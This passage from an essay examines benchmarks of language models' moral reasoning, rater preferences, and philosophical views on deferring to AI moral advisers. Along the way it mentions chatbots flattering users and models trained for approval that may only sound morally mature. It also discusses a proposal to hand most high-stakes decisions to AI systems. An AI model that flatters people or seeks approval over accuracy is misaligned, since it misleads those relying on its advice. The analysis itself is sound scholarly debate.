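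On the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take the small models' scores as a sign that small models, too, can organise moral considerations well. But the rewritten criteria may be so easy to meet that they don't distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Researchers could test this by scoring the experts' deliberately weak answers against the same criteria. If those answers also scored close to 90, the benchmark would no longer detect poor reasoning.

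The figure of 44% also depends on which model did the checking. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample of 100 scenarios. Only 23.8% of the human-written criteria broke the rule according to all three models. The same was true of 5.8% of the model-written criteria, so the three were not simply finding fault with everything. But GPT-5.4, as the only checker, also failed 31% of the model-written criteria, and anyone who applied its standard evenly would have to rewrite those too.

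Models did nearly all of the judging in this study, but some of their judgments need more moral insight than others. Reading comprehension is enough to check whether an answer mentions a dog's welfare, but deciding whether most good answers would mention it requires judging what makes an answer good, which is part of what the benchmark is supposed to test. The 84% to 89% coverage is therefore better supported than the gain of 18.4 points.

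### Stability under distraction

Lazar and Kilov's team raised the same worry about model judges in July 2026, comparing their use to having "the students mark each other's homework". Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tried to avoid using a judge. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 vignettes, then asked again after adding a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. A morally sensitive model should list much the same features both times.

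A program converted each feature into numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar the features in the two lists were. Identical features would score 1. Responses to entirely different vignettes averaged about 0.61, which served as the minimum for a pass. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model fell to about the minimum in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

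Kilov and colleagues conclude that distractions change how many features models list but mostly have little effect on the content, contrary to the pessimistic findings of 2025. However, their test is easy to pass, because a model's answers only have to be more alike than answers about two different stories. Suppose a model lists five features of a vignette and, after a distraction, repeats four of them almost word for word (a similarity of 0.9 each) but drops the fifth, whose closest remaining match scores 0.6. The average is 0.84, which is typical of the models' results, even though the missing feature might be the children in Ethan's vignette. It would be better to compare such scores with the similarity between a model's lists when it reads the same vignette twice without distractions.

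The 2025 and 2026 results are also compatible. The earlier experiment tested whether models find the right features, and the later one tested only whether they find the same features each time. The researchers acknowledge that a model that always gave the same generic list would do this perfectly. For the 2026 test, they also kept only vignettes with a high proportion of moral vocabulary, whereas the 2025 vignettes described the children's clothes without saying what they might mean. A model may be good at ignoring a distraction and still miss a fact that nobody has labelled as moral. But the 2026 models were also newer, and may be better.

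The emotional stories came from work by Shaw and colleagues, who, according to Zhu and Lazar, found that such distractions can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%. If a story can change a model's verdict while the model's list of relevant features stays the same, something other than the list must be influencing the verdict. The model would then be good at listing considerations but not competent at using them. To establish this, researchers would have to find both the changed verdict and the unchanged list in the same model.

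Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral abilities. About half had models justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts depended on those justifications. Zhu and Lazar say that their own results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### Who decides which considerations count

These tests rely on agreed considerations instead of an agreed verdict, and people agree on considerations more easily. The man with the trust fund and his family disagree about whether he should tell his spouse, but they could probably agree that honesty, the doctor's long hours and the risk to the marriage all bear on the question. In the July study, two experts checked 30 vignettes and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. But they were judging details chosen for their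 irrelevance, and it is harder to judge details that are neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant.

In one such case, from the 2025 vignettes, Julian's family is celebrating his grandmother's eightieth birthday at a restaurant, and she proudly serves him her favourite dish, grilled octopus. He has just finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. The vignette also mentions candles, silverware and a white tablecloth. People who think that animals' interests count will say that the octopus's intelligence is the hidden moral fact, while those who disagree will say that it is as irrelevant as the tablecloth, or that only Julian's feelings about it matter. A researcher who marks down either answer has taken a side in the dispute over eating animals.

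Weights bring back more of the disagreement. Two philosophers may both list honesty and the survival of the marriage, but if one gives honesty +3 and the marriage +1, and the other does the reverse, they are close to opposite verdicts. *MoReBench* relies on the expert who wrote the rubric and the one who reviewed it to settle such differences. LaCroix and Luccioni's objection to ethics benchmarks therefore still applies to the list of considerations and their weights, although it is somewhat weaker when the benchmark has no correct verdicts.

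Snoswell and colleagues would abandon ground truth except in extreme cases. They found that 75% of the papers they surveyed compared models' judgments with a reference standard, and only 15% assessed whether the judgments were reasonable. In their view, a reasonable adviser gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits advice well, because the man could reasonably tell his spouse tonight or see a marriage counsellor first. But someone still has to set the limits of the acceptable range.

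Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from August, suggest a different way to get correct answers. They separate two problems that evaluations often confuse:

- The value problem is to predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that someone in a population *π* will make judgment *j* about a moral question *q*.
- The norm problem is to produce a judgment *j* about *q* together with a justification that validly derives *j* from a moral theory *T*, applied to the morally relevant features of the case.

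A model can solve either problem without solving the other. It might predict perfectly how Americans would answer the man's letter but be unable to give a valid argument, or it might argue validly from Kant's theory to a conclusion that most Americans reject. Preference ratings are closer to the value problem, since they show what a population approves of.

Kierans and colleagues think *MoReBench* only partly addresses the norm problem. Its rubrics don't represent how each theory should be applied, so a low score can't distinguish a model that misunderstood a principle from one that understood it but applied it badly. They also object that a model can earn credit for mentioning a consideration that plays no part in its reasoning. A reply to the man could mention the doctor's right to know and then recommend silence without explaining what outweighs that right. As a remedy, they want experts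 from several ethical traditions to build shared datasets that record what each theory requires and how its principles apply to cases.

Such datasets would provide a limited kind of ground truth, because a researcher can check whether a conclusion follows from a theory without deciding whether the theory is true. Chiu and colleagues made a start with 150 further examples, each with a rubric based on one of five theories. Models averaged 66% on Kant's ethics and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. These rubrics also need some authority behind them, since Kantians disagree about what Kant's theory implies, but specialists can at least base their arguments on shared texts.

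A model that scored perfectly on every theory could show the man that a Kantian should tell the doctor about the money, and that a utilitarian should keep quiet if the truth would only make them both miserable. He would still have to decide which theory to follow, and the datasets would not contain the answer to that.

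## From high ratings to claims about moral knowledge

Some people hope that a more capable system could tell the man which theory to follow, or at least whether to tell the doctor about the money. The models' success in blind comparisons may seem to support this hope, through an argument like the following:

1. Raters prefer models' moral advice to advice from humans, even from an expert ethicist.
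2. Raters tend to prefer morally better advice, so the models' advice is morally better.
3. It is better because models are more capable than people in the ways that matter, having read more and being able to process more information.
4. Therefore, still more capable systems will know moral truths that people don't.

Few writers defend all four steps, and some who accept the conclusion reach it by another route.

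Premise 1 is true in a modest form. In the experiments by Meincke's team and by Dillion and colleagues, lay raters slightly preferred the model's advice to Appiah's, but too few experts took part to show a preference either way. Premise 2 is much weaker. Raters would probably reject advice to forge payslips, but people prefer chatbots that flatter them, and lay raters did not favour moral philosophers' answers over lay people's. The model's small lead could come from better moral judgment, a more pleasing style or both.

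Even if the models' advice really is a little better, the argument still needs premise 3, which explains why.

### Restating what people have written

The rival explanation is that models restate moral thinking from their training text in a form that people like. A model trained on such text and then on people's preferences could win blind comparisons by giving familiar good advice in an agreeable manner, without discovering anything. Appiah's remark about a "cultural average" fits this explanation. So does *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), which found a shared core in the moral reasoning of nearly all the models it tested and attributed that core to norms in their training text.

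Restated advice can still be good, just as a doctor can give good advice by repeating a textbook. But if AI systems take their moral views from human writing, more capable ones may stop improving once they have absorbed the best of that writing. *ProgressGym* (2024) similarly distinguishes amplifying existing moral concepts from producing new ones, and suggests that AI systems trained to do moral philosophy might produce new ones.

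Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that breadth of reading already gives models "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". His claim has some merit even if models only restate what they have read. Abolitionists published their arguments while most people around them accepted slavery, so someone who had read everything would have known better arguments than a typical citizen did. A model can also combine points about marriage, money and medicine that no single columnist would think of.

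But defenders of slavery also published their arguments. Terwiesch told the same magazine that a model can argue in the style of Appiah, Sam Harris, Mother Teresa or Barack Obama. A model that can argue for all of their views still needs a way to choose between them, and if it chooses the view most common in its training text or most popular with raters, it will repeat popular mistakes. Wide reading is therefore a better reason to expect a model to miss few considerations than to expect its verdicts to be right.

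Reading may also be a poor substitute for experience. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that first-personal experience is important for moral understanding. If she is right, someone whose spouse has deceived them may understand the doctor's position better than someone who has only read about deception. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog discusses a related worry in *Can AI do philosophy?*, that a system unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad, but replies that models trained on human data will probably pick up human intuitions. That may well be true, but such training would give models only the intuitions that people already have.

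### Does capability explain the quality?

The evidence is mixed on whether capability explains the quality of models' moral advice. If it did, larger models should give clearly better advice. Small models listed nearly as many of the philosophers' considerations as large ones did, which suggests that even a small model can learn them from its training text. But when the same models wrote ordinary answers, the large ones scored clearly higher.

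Zhu and Lazar suggest that models acquire moral concepts during their initial training on text, and that later training teaches them to select and organise considerations in an answer. If so, the large models' advantage could come partly from better later training, during which developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. Greater capability may help as well, because selecting and organising considerations is harder than listing them. These scores can't separate the two causes, because large and small models differ in both.

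Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models have mainly learned to sound morally mature. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and used another model to sort the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Model size explained only about 5% of the variation, and even the smallest model had an average stage of 5.17.

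Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to training models for approval. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A human philosopher would probably appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too. They also found no statistically significant difference between the kinds of training they compared, perhaps because developers had trained all the models for approval in some way. A few models justified their choices with principles that didn't seem to fit those choices. Such a mismatch would be better evidence of empty rhetoric, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either side of a dilemma at any stage.

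Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current models produce moral judgments without working out for themselves which principles to follow, on the grounds that they only predict the next piece of text. This reason is inconclusive, since a system might need to work out principles in order to predict well.

Lu's comparison with board games is more helpful. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive computation and rules that people had given it. AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. These systems found new strategies, which professional players then studied. Lu thinks it could be reasonable to say that an AI system had an ethics of its own if it developed new moral principles and people learned from them.

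However, anyone can verify who won a game of Go, so a program can learn which strange moves work, whereas from ratings it can learn only which strange moral ideas people like.

Researchers could test whether a model can reach moral conclusions that are absent from its training text. They could remove everything that condemns slavery, train a model on the rest, and ask it to examine the practice. If it concluded that slavery was wrong, it would not be repeating a verdict it had read. The experiment would be expensive, and the remaining text would still contain general arguments against cruelty. But a person might also discover that slavery is wrong by reasoning from such arguments.

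### An adviser in a slave-holding society

Imagine a society in which most citizens think slavery is right. A slaveholder in debt asks whether he may sell a woman without her child. One adviser tells him to keep the two together and sell some land instead. Another tells him to free them both, because he never had the right to own them. A researcher shows both replies to a large, representative sample of citizens without revealing who wrote them. Most prefer the advice to sell land, which they consider humane and practical, and find the other reply fanatical.

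The adviser who is right about slavery loses for that reason. A simple model shows how general the problem is. Suppose that advisers answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and that the citizens are right about 90 of them, all make the same ten mistakes, and approve of any answer they agree with.

| Adviser | Correct answers | Answers the citizens approve of |
|---|---|---|
| Shares all the citizens' opinions | 90 | 100 |
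| Is always right | 100 | 90 |
| Shares the citizens' ten mistakes and makes ten more | 80 | 90 |

The adviser who is always right gets a lower score than the one who shares the citizens' prejudices, and the same score as one who is wrong a fifth of the time. Moral knowledge raises an adviser's score only where the citizens already have that knowledge. Training an adviser on these ratings would teach it to stop objecting to slavery.

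Real raters judge by more than agreement, and some would admire a good argument for a conclusion they reject. That would weaken the effect, but some of it would remain as long as disagreement lowered the score at all. The sample also leaves out the people with the most at stake. If the enslaved people rated the replies too, the better adviser might get the higher score.

Defenders of ratings can reply that the citizens might change their minds. Later generations did condemn slavery, and they would rate the better adviser higher. Raters who spent a few weeks hearing the arguments and listening to enslaved people might make some of the same progress much sooner. If so, the problem lies with quick ratings, and raters with more time and information could give high scores to insight that they would otherwise mark down.

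This reply is probably right about some mistakes, but it assumes that people change their minds for good reasons. Later generations are not automatically wiser. If a society without slavery adopted it, the grandchildren would think less of the advisers their grandparents had admired. Researchers also can't wait until 2200 to collect ratings, and a few weeks may not be long enough for people to recognize their most stubborn errors. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, points out that people have already made the moral changes they resisted least. So the errors left for AI systems to correct are likely to be the ones people most want to keep.

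If a more capable system discovered a moral truth that almost nobody accepts, its ratings on that question would probably fall, so high ratings are a poor sign of such discoveries. Low ratings are also a poor sign, because many unpopular moral opinions are wrong.

### Other arguments for machine moral knowledge

Bentham's Bulldog expects advanced AI to do better than people at ethics, but doesn't argue from rating experiments. In the essay on handing off decisions, Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly every past society made terrible moral errors, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. On this view, AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, and people should eventually let them make most high-stakes decisions. Merely consulting them wouldn't be enough, because people would ignore the advice they most needed, for example about the suffering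 of wild animals.

The blogger would hand over power only to systems that have passed several tests, including one of philosophical ability. One proposed way to test that ability is to ask professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But their answers would be another set of ratings, and philosophers can share their society's errors, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery.

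In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One plan relies on the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The resulting systems would be slightly better than their graders and would grade the next generation, and so on.

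Grading the reasoning separately would help the adviser in the slave-holding society, if the graders could do it. But the blogger admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well. In that case, the grading would produce better and better defenders of both theories without showing which was true.

The researcher Carl Shulman proposes another plan, in which developers would build several systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then trust the best performers on moral questions. Because this plan doesn't use ratings of moral answers, it would not penalise a system for condemning slavery. It assumes that the methods that work for forecasting also work for ethics. Bentham's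 Bulldog grants that they may not, since good moral reasoning may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

The blogger also suggests trusting conclusions that different systems agree on. Agreement is good evidence when the systems reach it independently, but systems trained on mostly the same text may agree because they have all learned the same mistake.

*AI as IA* (2025) cites a 2018 proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for an artificial adviser better informed than any human moral expert. It adds that if superintelligent moral advisers become possible, superintelligent advisers on people's own interests probably will too. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that proposals to improve people's morals with AI assume that moral expertise exists and that developers can build it into machines. High ratings don't establish either assumption.

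### Whether to act on an expert's word

Even if someone established that a particular system was a moral expert, it would still be a separate question whether people should follow its advice without understanding the reasons for it.

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks people usually shouldn't rely on moral claims that come without reasons. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she calls such claims "pure moral testimony" and argues that a person who relies on them lacks moral understanding. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and move from the reasons to the verdict and back. They can also do these things in similar cases that nobody has explained to them.

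Hills adapts an example from Kant. One shopkeeper gives customers the right change because it is his duty, and another because honesty is good for business. Hills adds someone who does it only because a trusted person said it was right. This person does the right thing, perhaps with good motives, but not for the reasons that make it right. The same would be true of the man with the trust fund if he confessed only because a model told him to. He also might not know what to tell his spouse the next time he faced such a decision. *Rage against the authority machines* applies this point to artificial moral advisers, arguing that deferring to them spreads little understanding and that understanding helps people with new situations.

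Hills has no objection to advice that people assess for themselves, so her view doesn't rule out using a model like GPT-4, which gave reasons in its reply about the trust fund. The danger is that people may not assess the advice. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people followed ChatGPT's recommendation just as readily when it came without an argument.

She also accepts that some people should do as they are told. Someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who can. She describes a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. Peter had reason to doubt his own judgment, whereas the slaveholder probably thinks his is fine.

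David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* (2014) that people sometimes have a duty to follow a moral expert. Other things being equal, they ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and following someone more reliable reduces that risk. Suppose the man answers 60% of yes-or-no questions like his correctly, the model answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the model is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the man is right is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When they disagree, the model is therefore right about 73% of the time (0.32 ÷ 0.44). If the man ignores the model's advice because he prefers to make up his own mind, his spouse bears much of the risk.

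If the model were right only half the time, the man would be right in 60% of their disagreements and should trust himself. Enoch's argument therefore requires knowing who is more reliable, which we can't learn from ratings.

Enoch's own example uses a track record. Whenever a war breaks out, the narrator at first thinks his country is in the right, but within weeks he shares the criticisms that his colleague Alon made from the start. Enoch thinks the narrator should follow Alon when another war begins and he has to vote on funding it. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, agrees about the vote but denies that Alon has superior moral knowledge. In Dowding's view, Alon merely stays calm and so predicts what the narrator will think once he has calmed down, and the narrator's own later judgment is still the standard.

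Dowding's objection matters for claims about what Alon knows, but less for the decision, since calm judgment is a good reason to listen to someone. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of a teacher who is annoyed with a disruptive student and lets a colleague suggest the grade for the student's paper. Nobody finds this odd. Similarly, the man with the trust fund is too involved to judge his own marriage fairly. He could consult a model for that reason without believing that it knows more about morality than he does, though he would need one that doesn't flatter him.

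Hills and Enoch are closer in practice than they first appear. Hills allows deference when a person's own judgment is poor, and Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about it. He thinks the oddity concerns emotions, which respond more to particular good or bad things than to rightness in general. A man who confesses only because an expert called it right may feel nothing about how his lie affected the doctor. Robert Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), suggests that both points can be true. Finding the answer oneself would be better, but when that is too demanding, the risk of acting wrongly may almost always be a good enough reason to defer.

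*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that where AI is more accurate than human experts, people should weigh its output with the rest of their evidence, not substitute it for their own judgment. A model's verdict given without reasons deserves less weight on moral questions, where nobody has shown that models are more accurate. But the man can check many of the model's reasons himself. If the advice mentions that the doctor has worked long hours without knowing about the money, the man can see that this is true and that it matters, whether or not the model is an expert.
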